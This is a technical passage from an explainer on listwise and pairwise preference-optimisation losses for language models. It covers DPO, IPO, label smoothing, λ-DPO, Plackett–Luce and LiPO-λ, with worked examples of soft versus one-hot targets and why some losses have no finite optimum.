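| softmax(r/α), α = 2 | 0.422 | 0.329 | 0.155 | 0.094 | 1.241 |
| softmax(r/α), α = 1 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.987 |
| softmax(r/α), α = 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| softmax(r/α), α → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average win probability / sum | 0.369 | 0.327 | 0.192 | 0.112 | 1.295 |
| Average win from ranks / sum | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 1.212 |

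Training on a set can reduce the loss from log K, at best, to the target's entropy. For these four candidates, the largest possible reduction is 0.399 with the softmax at α = 1 but only 0.092 with the average win probabilities.

The flatness comes from the averaging, and it gets worse with more candidates. Each pair contributes a total of 1 to the matrix, because the two win probabilities sum to 1, and each diagonal entry contributes 0.5. The whole matrix therefore always sums to K²/2 and the labels to K/2. The best possible candidate wins every comparison and has a label of (K − 0.5)/K. Its share of the total is

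((K − 0.5)/K) / (K/2) = (2K − 1)/K²

For K = 8 this is 15/64, or about 0.23, compared with 0.125 for a uniform target. The runner-up gets 13/64. So even if the reward model gives the best response a 100% chance of beating the runner-up, the target gives the best response only 15/28 of their combined probability, or 54%. A softmax target computed from Bradley–Terry rewards would keep the pair's original win probability.

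The softmax loss did poorly in LiPO's experiments. Liu and colleagues explain that this loss suits sparse labels, such as records of which search result a user clicked, whereas sampled responses are all plausible and get dense labels. That may be right, but their conversion also made the target nearly uniform. Because the experiment tests the loss together with this conversion, it provides little evidence about the same loss with a sharper target. One could get a sharper target from the same matrix by fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to each candidate and applying the softmax to those rewards.

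Dividing by the sum is also unsafe for ordinary rewards. The running example's rewards would give (0.8, 0.6, 0, −0.4), which isn't a probability distribution. Adding 10 to every reward first would give (0.28, 0.27, 0.24, 0.21), so the result depends on where the reward scale starts. The softmax is unaffected by such shifts, but this also means that the target doesn't indicate whether every response to a prompt was bad. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* uses that information separately, taking the mean reward of a prompt's samples as a measure of how difficult the prompt is for the model.

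If several people each pick their favourite candidate, each candidate's share of the picks is its target probability. With ten people, the share for a candidate that 30% of the population would choose has a standard error of about 0.14. A single person's pick gives a one-hot target, but one pick per prompt can still be enough if there are many similar prompts, because the picks average out to the population's shares across those prompts, as hard labels on pairs do.

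### Setting the target temperature

With a softmax target, a candidate whose reward is g points above another's gets exp(g/α) times as much probability. The effect of a given α therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

At the default α of 0.01 that Chen and colleagues use for InfoNCA, a response rated half a point higher than another gets exp(50) times the other's target probability if the ratings are unscaled. If the ratings were first scaled to between 0 and 1, the factor would still be exp(5), or 148, as in the table's row for α = 0.1. The default target is therefore almost one-hot unless two responses tie for first place. The target for the softmax loss in LiPO is close to uniform, although Liu and colleagues treat the two methods as the same.

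One way to set α is to make the target as confident as the people whose preferences it represents. Take pairs of responses whose rewards differ by about g, ask people to compare them, and let q be the share of comparisons that the higher-scoring response wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, q = σ(g/α), so

α = g / log( q/(1 − q) )

If a one-point lead wins 60% of comparisons, α should be about 2.5. If it wins 90%, α should be about 0.46.

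Without human comparisons, one can at least correct for noise in the rewards. Suppose a candidate's measured reward is its true reward plus a random error, both normally distributed. Let κ be the share of the variance in measured reward within a candidate set that comes from true differences. The best estimate of each true reward is then the measured reward shrunk towards the set's mean by the factor κ. Using these estimates in the softmax is the same as replacing α by α/κ. One can estimate κ by scoring the same responses twice and taking the correlation between the two scorings within each set. If the correlation is 0.5, α doubles. In the running example, doubling α from 1 to 2 lowers A's target probability from 0.56 to 0.42.

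This corrects only for random errors. A judge that favours long answers will do so both times, so its scores will correlate and look reliable. Filters such as the LLM-jp team's length limit address that kind of error.

Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, so that one value of α suits every prompt, inflates tiny differences. For example, ratings of 8.1, 8.0, 8.0 and 7.9 give the first response a target probability of 0.28 at α = 1, but 0.65 after this scaling. Dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole dataset sets the scale without turning a near-tie into a clear win.

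It is unclear how much the exact value of α matters. In the InfoNCA experiments, Chen and colleagues tried five values of α from 0.01 to 3.33 and eight of β from 0.0003 to 1, and found that scores on the MT-bench benchmark were more sensitive to β than to α. On a 10-point scale, the smallest α gives an almost one-hot target, while with the largest, a one-point lead multiplies a response's probability by only 1.35. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests tuning β first.

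### Several criteria at once: λ-DPO

Labels often cover several criteria, such as the four aspects that UltraFeedback scores. The simple approach is to average them into one reward. In λ-DPO, Sun and colleagues, whose paper also goes by the title *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Dynamic Preference Alignment*, make a separate target p^(k) for each of m criteria. They describe a softmax of the rewards with no temperature, so α = 1. The final target is a mixture:

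p^λ_i = Σ_k λ_k p^(k)_i

The weights λ_k are non-negative and sum to 1. Putting the mixture into the listwise loss gives

−Σ_i p^λ_i log P_θ,i = Σ_k λ_k ( −Σ_i p^(k)_i log P_θ,i )

The expression in brackets is the loss for criterion k alone, so mixing the targets is the same as mixing the losses, as the paper's appendix also shows. The published code computes four losses and adds them with weights λ_k.

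Mixing targets is different from mixing rewards, and the difference matters when criteria conflict. Suppose response A has a reward of 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, B has 0 and 3, and C has 2 for both. With equal weights and α = 1, averaging the rewards first gives a target of (0.27, 0.27, 0.45), so C gets the highest probability. Averaging the two targets instead gives (0.37, 0.37, 0.26). C's target is then below 1/3, so the first gradient step lowers the probability of the only response that is good on both criteria. In λ-DPO, a response gets a high probability by being the best on some criterion. Averaging the rewards is the better choice if the developer wants answers that are acceptable on all of them.

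The code also departs from the paper's equations by dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens when computing scores, while the equations use the sum. If training raises the log-probability of a 300-token response by 30, its score with β = 0.1 is 3 under the equations but 0.01 in the code. With scores that small, P_θ stays close to uniform, and the policy hardly gets nearer to the target, however carefully one has chosen it.

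Sun and colleagues claim that users can adjust the trained model's behaviour by choosing a different λ, without retraining. The method as they describe it can't do this, because training produces a single set of weights that doesn't take λ as an input. P_θ depends on the policy, the reference policy and β, but not on λ. During training, λ enters only the target, and in the code the policy receives only the prompt and response. They mention conditioning on user-specified preferences as an alternative to sampling λ at random, but give no mechanism for passing those preferences to the model. They also say that the method works without changing prompts or decoding, which rules out the obvious ways to do so.

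Drawing λ at random for each prompt doesn't change this. The loss is linear in λ, so its average over random draws equals the loss at the average λ. For a uniform draw over all possible weights, that average is 1/m for every criterion:

E_λ( Σ_k λ_k L^(k) ) = (1/m) Σ_k L^(k)

The policy therefore learns the equal-weight mixture, and the random draws only add noise to the gradient. The paper's ablations of λ compare separate training runs with different weights, so they don't test whether one trained model can be steered.

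The same argument applies to a scheduler that Sun and colleagues propose, which fits a polynomial to the benchmark accuracy of earlier runs and then samples promising values of λ more often. The probability-weighted average of the ten sampled vectors they list is about (0.20, 0.23, 0.32, 0.25), so sampling from the list amounts to training with those fixed weights, apart from gradient noise. To give users control over λ, the developer would have to include it in the policy's input, for example as text in the prompt, during both training and use. The scores could then differ with λ, and the policy could learn a different distribution for each setting.

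## What a zero-entropy target does to training

The possible targets over K candidates form the probability simplex. For three candidates this is a triangle, with the uniform target at the centre and a one-hot target at each corner. Sun and colleagues argue that pairwise DPO always trains towards a corner, where the entropy is zero, and that this limits what a policy can learn from preference data.

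A one-hot label discards the strength of the preference, so a response that 55% of people prefer gets the same target as one that 99% prefer. Pairwise training also ignores the other candidates for the prompt, even when the labels are soft. With a one-hot target, no finite margin between the two responses minimises the loss, so training keeps widening the margin for as long as it runs.

### The optimal margin

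Write m for the margin s_w − s_l. With a soft target (q, 1 − q), the loss on a pair simplifies to

L(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − q)m

and its derivative is

dL/dm = σ(m) − q

If q is below 1, the derivative is zero at m = log(q/(1 − q)). For q = 0.8 this is log 4, or about 1.39. The margin is β times the gap between the two log-ratios, so with β = 0.1 the gap has to reach about 14. The odds of writing y_w instead of y_l are then about a million times higher than under the reference policy. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, this is a change of only about 7% per token.

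If q = 1, the term (1 − q)m disappears and the derivative is σ(m) − 1. This is negative for every finite m, so training widens the margin.

| Margin | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 | Loss, q = 1 | Gradient, q = 1 | Loss, q = 0.8 | Gradient, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 | 0.693 | −0.300 |
| 1.39 | 13.9 | 0.223 | −0.200 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | −0.119 | 0.527 | +0.081 |
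| 5 | 50 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 1.007 | +0.193 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | 2.000 | +0.200 |

With the soft target, the gradient changes sign at a margin of 1.39, so training reduces larger margins, whereas the one-hot gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never changes sign. The one-hot optimum is therefore infinitely far away, and the margin moves towards it slowly. If the margin could move freely under plain gradient descent with small steps, the time to reach a margin of m would be proportional to exp(m) + m − 1, so reaching 10 would take about 145 times as long as reaching 5. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, is faster because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, which partly compensates for their shrinking.

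### Why a larger β doesn't help at the optimum

With a soft target, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. The log-ratio gap at the optimum is log(q/(1 − q))/β, which for q = 0.8 falls from 13.9 to 1.39 when β rises from 0.1 to 1. With q = 1 the numerator is infinite, so the gap is infinite for any β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large β is.

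They trace this to how the underlying objective values a win. In their general form, the policy maximises

E( Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that people prefer y to a comparison response y′, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. Under this Ψ, raising a win probability from 99% to 99.33% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. As the probability approaches 1, the possible gain grows without limit and eventually outweighs any fixed penalty.

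Real preferences are rarely so certain, but they often look that way in small samples. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer to another 80% of the time. With only a few labels, it may well win every comparison, and the optimal policy for those labels then gives the other response zero probability.

They also ran toy experiments with three possible responses and a policy made of three adjustable numbers. In one, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on A at every value of β they tried. In another, DPO drove a response that had never won to zero, again whatever the value of β. They expect this second pattern to be common in real data, since a small dataset contains many responses that appear once and lose. (The dataset printed for the second experiment must be a misprint. It compares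 only A with B, so neither DPO nor the alternative loss in the experiment would depend on C's score.)

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, 2024) prove a more general result. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own free parameter, every global minimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins, for any positive β. They argue that these assumptions are more realistic than they look, because policies have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one or a few labels.

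### What stops the drift in practice

In practice, training stops at a finite margin. If the typical margin is 5 when it stops, the log-ratio gap is 50 at β = 0.1 but only 5 at β = 1. So β affects the result of a run of ordinary length, even though it doesn't affect the optimum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) saw this in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, where they trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles for two passes through the data and found that DPO needed a larger β to stay stable and avoid overfitting.

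Shared parameters also limit the margins, because a weight change that widens one may narrow another. All the margins can grow without bound only if some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly. Training a large network on the same pairs enough times can often produce such a setting.

Contradictory labels can also make the optimum finite. If A beats B in one comparison and loses to B in another, the total loss is lowest at a margin of 0. Likewise, in a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. For one prompt with freely adjustable scores, the optimum is finite whenever a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. A DPO dataset with one labelled pair per prompt cannot meet this condition within a prompt, so any contradictions have to come from similar prompts with different winners.

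### A one-hot label can be a sample from a soft preference

A one-hot label need not mean that the preference is certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, so each recorded label is one draw from it. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, model the data in the same way. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, write the DPO loss with such a random label I, which is 1 if y_1 wins and 0 if y_2 wins:

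L = −I log σ(m) − (1 − I) log σ(−m)

Here m is the score of y_1 minus the score of y_2, whichever of them won. Now suppose n people label the same pair and k of them choose y_1. The average of the n losses is

−(k/n) log σ(m) − (1 − k/n) log σ(−m)

If k of n repeated labels prefer y_1, averaging their hard losses gives the soft loss with the label frequency q = k/n as its target. When four of five labels prefer y_1, the optimal margin is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

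This result depends on the cross-entropy. Jiang and colleagues propose a method that instead maximises the average probability the model gives to the recorded choice. If 80% of labels favour y_1, that average is 0.8P + 0.2(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.6P, where P is the probability on y_1. It is highest at P = 1, so only a separate regularisation term keeps the policy from putting all its probability on y_1.

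Cross-entropy becomes a problem when each pair has only one label, because k/n is then always 0 or 1. If the true preference is 80%, a fifth of these labels favour the less popular response, and the loss on those pairs is minimised by an infinite margin in the wrong direction. Adding labels helps only gradually, because k/n is still 0 or 1 whenever they all agree. At the same 80% preference, this happens 52% of the time with three labels, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

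Single labels can still average out across prompts if the policy treats similar prompts alike. This works best on the first pass through the data. The policy has not yet trained on a new pair's label, so the pair's gradient, averaged over the labels people might have given, equals the soft gradient. On later passes, the policy fits the particular labels recorded. One pass over many pairs should therefore cause less drift than several passes over a few.

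None of this applies when a fixed rule produces the label. Many recipes score both responses with a reward model and always mark the higher-scoring one as chosen. A lead of 0.1 produces the same label every time, so repeating the labelling cannot reveal that the two responses are nearly equal. Drawing the label at random with probability σ((r_1 − r_2)/α) would restore information about the size of the gap on average. Using that probability as a soft target does the same without the sampling noise.

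### One-hot targets on more than two candidates

A hard label is a stronger claim on a longer list than on a pair. With a one-hot target on candidate A, the listwise loss approaches 0 only if A's margin over every rival grows without limit. In the running example, A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. DPO on A and D pushes the margin between them towards infinity, but the hard label exaggerates only a little, because at α = 1 the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 95% chance of beating D. A one-hot target on all four candidates also pushes the margin between A and B towards infinity, although A has only a 62% chance of beating B.

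Training also erases the order of the rivals. It lowers each rival's score in proportion to that rival's probability under P_θ, so higher scores fall faster. If the scores can move freely, B, C and D end up with equal scores, far below A's.

The listwise loss has a finite optimum only if every candidate in the set has a positive target probability. This is because the score that minimises the loss is log p*_i plus a constant, which is finite only if p*_i is positive. A target can fail this condition even when its entropy is above zero. Suppose A and B tie with rewards of 2, while C and D keep their rewards of 0 and −1. As α approaches 0, the target approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), whose entropy is log 2, or about 0.693. Training on this limiting target keeps the scores of A and B equal but pushes them above those of C and D without limit.

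A very small positive target makes little difference. At α = 0.1, the optimal margins of A over B, C and D in the original example are 5, 20 and 30. With β = 0.1, a margin of 30 requires a log-ratio gap of 300. Training would normally stop long before reaching that gap, and until then the gradients would be almost the same as with a one-hot target.

### Label smoothing and IPO

The simplest remedy is to move the label away from the corner. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, treat DPO and its relatives as classification. The model distribution over the pair is the classifier's output, and each method combines a label with a loss. DPO uses a one-hot label with cross-entropy. Replacing the label by (1 − ε, ε), with ε between 0 and ½, gives label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO:

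L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The optimal margin is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01.

Label smoothing is sensible when a policy would otherwise memorise single labels. But if the labels already average out across similar prompts, smoothing softens the target a second time. With a true preference of 80% and ε = 0.2, the average target is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the optimal margin is 0.75 instead of 1.39.

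IPO, the squared-error relative of DPO, is the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose. They replace the unbounded Ψ with Ψ(p) = p, so that the objective values the win probability itself. A probability can't exceed 1, which means that a strong enough penalty always keeps the policy near the reference. In terms of the log-ratio gap h = (s_w − s_l)/β, the loss on a labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

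L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

For a pair on its own, IPO's optimal gap is 1/(2β), or 5 at β = 0.1, and its optimal margin is ½ for every β. If y_1 always beats the only other possible response and the reference policy writes each half the time, IPO's optimal policy writes y_1 with probability σ(1/(2β)). This is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's optimum is 100% each time. Calandriello and colleagues attribute IPO's regularisation to the quadratic loss, which discourages large gaps, and note that DPO's minimum on a finite dataset is not regularised in this way.

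Asadi and colleagues instead argue that IPO's optimum is finite because its target margin of ½ corresponds to a soft label of σ(½) ≈ 0.62. Label smoothing also makes the optimum finite for the cross-entropy loss. They are right about the optimum, but the two losses behave differently beyond it. At larger margins, the gradient of the smoothed loss with respect to the margin never exceeds ε, while IPO's keeps growing in proportion to the overshoot. IPO therefore holds margins near their target more firmly, even when a large margin is justified.

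Both methods use the same target for every pair, so neither recovers the strength of a preference from a single label. Fisch and colleagues show that, under IPO, more evidence that a response is better can reduce its lead. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, with one label each. IPO sets both margins to ½, which puts A ahead of C by 1. If a third label is added in which A beats C, its target is also ½, and the best fit to all three labels puts A ahead of C by only ⅔. Label smoothing has the same flaw. With ε = 0.2, the third label reduces A's lead over C from 2.77 to 1.94.

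IPO's ranking can also depend heavily on the sampling distribution. In their 2026 paper on sampling, Chen and colleagues construct preferences that order the responses without cycles, but for which IPO can rank the best response anywhere but last. This can't happen if the preference between two responses is always at least as strong as the preference between either of them and a response ranked in between, as it is under the Bradley–Terry model.

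### Regression on reward differences

A reward model can supply a different finite target for each pair. Fisch and colleagues train the policy so that its margins match the differences between rewards:

L = ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) − (s_1 − s_2) )²

In the running example, the optimal margin is 3 for A over D and 0.5 for A over B. Extra pairs no longer cause the odd compromise, because reward differences add up, so A's lead over C equals its lead over B plus B's lead over C. Apart from the scale of β, IPO is the special case in which the winner's reward is always 1 and the loser's is always 0. Fisch and colleagues also prove that if the training pairs cover all possible responses, minimising this loss gives the optimal policy for the original KL-regularised objective.

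The regression, applied to every pair in a candidate set, has the same optimum as the listwise loss with α = 1, s_i = r_i + c. Unlike the listwise loss, the squared error penalises a mistake in the margin between C and D as much as an equal mistake in the margin between A and B. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy while keeping the reward-based targets gives the soft pairwise loss, which Asadi and colleagues say is the same as an existing method called RPO.

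The reward model itself usually learns from one-hot labels, so the divergence could reappear there. Fisch and colleagues answer that any real-valued reward model gives finite reward differences and that developers can regularise it separately from the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had similarly observed that reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback in practice underfit labels whose ideal rewards would be infinite, which helps to keep the policy near the reference. DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model.

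Fisch and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts and made the labels misleading on purpose. They used one reward model as the true judge and, from the pairs it labelled, selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Regression on a learned reward beat both DPO and IPO where the longer summary won half the time or less, and also where it won more than 60% of the time.

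An extended version used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, and a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π_θ). For each batch, the policy trained towards whichever reward model it already matched best. This version did especially well when the labels favoured short summaries, but it required knowing the bias in advance. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of a single reward model did not improve results.

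On an ordinary dataset of helpfulness preferences, the benefit nearly vanished. When another language model judged the outputs against DPO's, regression on one reward model won 48.2% of the comparisons and lost 48.2%, while the version with five reward models won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. These results suggest that infinite optimal margins did little harm in that setting. In their summarisation experiments, Fisch and colleagues tuned β and chose checkpoints on validation data, which limits the drift for DPO as well.

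### Controlling where the probability goes

A finite margin still leaves both responses free to become more or less likely together, under IPO as well as DPO. Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with β = 1, a label of (10/11, 1/11) and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the winner and 0.01 for the loser. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the winner is 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002, where even the winner has become less likely than before. (The paper's second example gives the winner 0.001, which makes it only 5 times as likely.)

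Their method, C-3DPO, which a later version of the paper renames C2-DPO, adds a constraint. For any function φ that always increases or always decreases,

φ(π_θ(y_w|x)) + φ(π_θ(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x))

Since the right-hand side is fixed, the two probabilities can't both rise or both fall. They prove that if the label favours the winner, the winner's probability must rise and the loser's must fall. With φ = log, the constraint is s_w + s_l = 0. In the example, the only solution is a probability of about 0.063 for the winner and 0.0032 for the loser. In practice, they add a penalty to the DPO loss for violating the constraint. They report better scores than DPO on MT-bench with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

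The constraint barely limits the margin when the label is one-hot. Because a probability can't exceed 1, s_w is at most −β log π_ref(y_w|x). At β = 0.1, a response with a log-probability of −300 under the reference policy can therefore have a score of up to 30 and a margin of up to 60, far beyond the range where the DPO gradient is noticeable. The constraint guards against a good response becoming less likely (see the later section on diagnosing training). A soft label or early stopping controls the size of the margin.

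### When a sharp target is right

If a program can check the answer to a problem, a correct response is certainly better than an incorrect one, and a one-hot label on the pair is accurate. Smoothing the label with ε = 0.2 would assign a probability of 0.2 to the incorrect response being better. In a larger candidate set, a one-hot target is accurate only if exactly one response is correct. If several responses are correct and nothing else distinguishes them, they should share the probability equally.

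Unlimited training can cause overfitting even when the labels are accurate. In the arithmetic puzzles that Zhang and colleagues used, every chosen response was correct and every rejected one had an error in its format or reasoning. DPO still needed a larger β to avoid overfitting, and even at its best β it did no better than the starting model on kinds of puzzle missing from the training data. IPO was less sensitive to β. Whether IPO helped with new kinds of puzzle is unclear, because the paper's text reports an improvement but, according to the caption of the corresponding figure, neither method improved generalisation. The model had only 124 million parameters, so these results may not hold for larger models.

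A hard label is also a reasonable approximation when the gap in quality is wide and training is short. For A and D in the running example, the soft label at α = 1 is 0.95 and the optimal margin is 3. Training on either the hard or the soft label increases the margin until it reaches 3. For A and B, the optimal margin is 0.5, which is a log-ratio gap of 5 at β = 0.1. Once the margin passes 0.5, each step with the hard label moves the policy further from the optimum.

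## Choosing a loss for ranked or scored sets

The cross-entropy loss with a soft target needs a reward for every candidate, on a scale where the size of the difference between rewards is meaningful. Many datasets have only a ranking, a division into accepted and rejected answers, or test results with many ties. Other losses suit these labels, and most come from learning to rank, the study of how to train search engines to put documents in order. In the LiPO paper, Liu and colleagues adapt several to language models, treating the prompt as the search query and the responses as the documents.

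All the losses below depend only on differences between scores, so Z(x) cancels. Liu and colleagues also tried fitting each score to its label separately, for example by minimising Σ_i (ψ_i − s_i)², which did badly. LiPO's labels average 0.5 within a set and β was 0.05, so a perfect fit would make a typical candidate about exp(10), or 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. But the candidates came from the reference policy, and the ratio π_θ/π_ref averages 1 over that policy's responses, so training can't make all its usual responses more likely at once.

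### The logistic loss over all pairs

The simplest way to use a ranking is to apply the DPO loss to every pair in it:

L = −Σ_{i above j} log σ(s_i − s_j)

This loss only requires labels showing which response in a pair is better. With K = 2 responses, it is the DPO loss. Tied or unjudged pairs are left out of the sum, so the ranking doesn't have to be complete.

At the start every score is 0 and σ(0) = ½, so each pair adds −½ to the gradient for its winner's score and +½ to that for its loser's. In the running example, where A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1.5, 0 and −1, A wins three comparisons, B wins two and loses one, C wins one and loses two, and D loses all three. The gradient coefficients on their log-probabilities, in units of β, are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. A negative coefficient means training raises the candidate's log-probability, so the signs are the reverse of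 those in the earlier table of pushes.

The coefficients are evenly spaced, so the first step separates A from B as much as B from C, even though the rewards differ by half a point in the first pair and one and a half in the second. As with a single hard-labelled pair, no finite margin minimises the loss. Replacing the logistic loss on each pair with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)) gives a pairwise method that Liu and colleagues identify as a version of SLiC. The hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches 1, which keeps the optimum finite, but this threshold is the same for every pair.

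### Plackett–Luce: a chain of one-hot choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best of all K responses, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. Each pick follows a softmax over the responses still available. If s_(k) is the score of the response ranked k-th, the negative log-probability of the whole ranking is

L = Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} ( −s_(k) + log Σ_{j≥k} exp(s_(j)) )

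This loss is the listwise form of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues derived. Liu and colleagues classify an earlier method, PRO, as using the same loss. With two responses (K = 2), there is only one choice, so the loss is exactly pairwise DPO.

Every term in the sum is the listwise cross-entropy loss with a one-hot target, on a set that shrinks by one each time. Its gradient is the model probability minus the target, as before. At the start the model distribution is uniform over whatever remains, so the coefficients are easy to add up:

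| Choice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from {A, B, C, D} | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B from {B, C, D} | 0 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C from {C, D} | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum | −0.75 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 1.08 |

The first choice pushes B down, but the second pushes it up by more, which corrects the main fault of a one-hot target on A. D's coefficient is the largest in magnitude because D loses in all three choices, while A appears in only one. The coefficients of neighbours in the ranking differ by ⅓ for A and B, ½ for B and C, and 1 for C and D, so the first step separates the two worst responses the most. With eight candidates the imbalance is greater, with a difference of 1/7 between the top two and 1 between the bottom two.

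Ranking more responses doesn't soften the training target. A ranking of eight responses gives seven one-hot choices, compared with one for a pair, and the loss on each choice approaches its minimum only as the margin goes to infinity. Repeated rankings of the same responses can still average out to a soft target if they disagree, as repeated labels on a pair can.

The loss also depends only on the order of the responses, so Liu and colleagues' two lists of labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), both give first coefficients of −0.67, −0.17 and 0.83. Ties cause a related problem because the formula needs a strict order. If a developer breaks a tie at random, training pushes two equally good responses apart.

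The Plackett–Luce loss is most appropriate when people ranked the responses, because it is then the negative log-likelihood of the data under a stated model. It is harder to justify when a reward model produced the ranking, because the developer had the scores and kept only their order.

### LiPO-λ: weights from gain and rank discount

LiPO-λ keeps the sum over pairs and gives each pair a weight that depends on the labels and on the current ranking. The weights come from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of search quality. Each candidate has a gain G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1, where ψ_i is its label between 0 and 1. Sort the candidates by their current scores, and let k_i be the position of candidate i. Position k has a discount factor d(k) = 1/log(1 + k), which falls from 1.44 in first place to 0.91, 0.72 and 0.62 in the next three. Then

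DCG = Σ_i G_i d(k_i)

so the measure is highest when the best responses come first. If candidates i and j swap places, DCG changes by

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |d(k_i) − d(k_j)|

and this is the weight in the loss:

L = −Σ_{ψ_i > ψ_j} Δ_ij log σ(s_i − s_j)

For the running example, the labels are LiPO's average win probabilities: 0.739, 0.655, 0.383 and 0.223. The table gives the weights when the policy's scores rank the candidates correctly and when they rank them in reverse.

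| Pair | Scores rank A, B, C, D | Scores rank D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| A and C | 0.263 | 0.105 |
| A and D | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| B and C | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| B and D | 0.118 | 0.294 |
| C and D | 0.014 | 0.073 |

The order of C and D hardly matters when D is ranked last, but when D is ranked first, moving even C above it would improve DCG, and the pair's weight is five times as large. A pair's contribution therefore depends on the other candidates, so the loss is listwise even though its formula is a sum over pairs.

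At the start of training, all scores are 0, so the ranking depends on how the sorting code breaks ties. If it returns A, B, C, D, the first gradient coefficients are −0.36, −0.06, 0.15 and 0.27. These are close to the coefficients for the soft softmax target at α = 1, which are −0.31, −0.09, 0.17 and 0.22. The reverse order gives −0.26, −0.17, 0.04 and 0.39.

With K = 2, the LiPO-λ loss is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.53 |G_w − G_l|, where G_w and G_l are the gains of the preferred and rejected responses. It therefore gives less weight to pairs with similar labels, and it matches DPO, up to a constant factor, only if every pair in the dataset has the same gap in gain. Liu and colleagues prove exact equivalence to DPO only for the unweighted logistic loss.

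LiPO-λ's advantage over Plackett–Luce is that it uses the sizes of the labels as well as their order. Its weights for the list (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) are roughly 40 to 60 times smaller than for (0.99, 0.50, 0.01), so near-ties have little influence on training. But the labels affect only the weight of each pair. Any pair with unequal labels has a positive weight, and its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so LiPO-λ has no finite optimum. A soft target or a regression on reward differences instead gives each pair its own target margin.

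DCG may not be the right measure for a language model. Its discount makes sense for search results, which people read from the top. A chatbot usually shows one response, and the scores that DCG sorts don't indicate which response the policy is most likely to write. Emphasising the top of the list still makes sense if the policy rarely writes poor responses, but the logarithmic discount is a convention from search.

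### Permutative Preference Alignment: a smooth ranking metric

One can also try to maximise the metric directly. In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) use normalised DCG (NDCG), which is DCG divided by its highest possible value for the set. Directly maximising it is hard because a small change in a score usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

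The method's 2024 preprint, *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, gives a smooth replacement for sorting. For position k and candidate j, it defines

P_kj = softmax_j( ( (K + 1 − 2k) s_j − Σ_l |s_j − s_l| ) / τ )

This is roughly the probability that candidate j belongs in position k. As the constant τ approaches 0, the matrix P approaches the exact sorting of the scores. Each row sums to 1, and a further rescaling makes each column sum to 1 as well. With P̃ as the rescaled matrix and N as the highest possible DCG, the loss is

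L = −(1/N) Σ_k d(k) Σ_j P̃_kj G_j

The inner sum is the expected gain in position k. At the start, the gradient coefficients are proportional to the average gain minus each candidate's own gain. So in the running example, A and B both go up, and arbitrary tie-breaking doesn't affect the first step.

The preprint doesn't give the form for two candidates, but it follows from the formula. With m = s_w − s_l, both rows of P contain σ(m/τ) and σ(−m/τ), the columns already sum to 1, and the loss becomes

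L = −1 + c σ(−m/τ)

where c is a positive constant that depends on the two labels. DPO has −log σ(m) instead, so this method does not reduce to DPO.

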